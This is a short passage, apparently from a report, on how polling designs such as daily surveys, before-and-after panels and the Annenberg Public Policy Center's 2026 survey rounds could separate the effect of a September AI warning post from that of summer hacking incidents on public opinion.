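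Daily polls in early September could have helped narrow down the possible causes, because a sudden jump on the day after the post would have been hard to attribute to slow changes such as growing fear of unemployment. Pollsters could also question the same people before and after a warning and compare those who heard it with those who didn't. That comparison would be imperfect, because people who follow AI news differ from people who don't.

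The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) provides a baseline for some of this work. It surveyed about 1,300 Americans in February and March 2026, and again in June and July, using the same core questions about AI. Both rounds came before the September warnings, so they show how much opinion was already changing. A third round could show whether opinion then changed faster, but it would not separate the effect of Coxon's post from that of the summer's hacking incidents.
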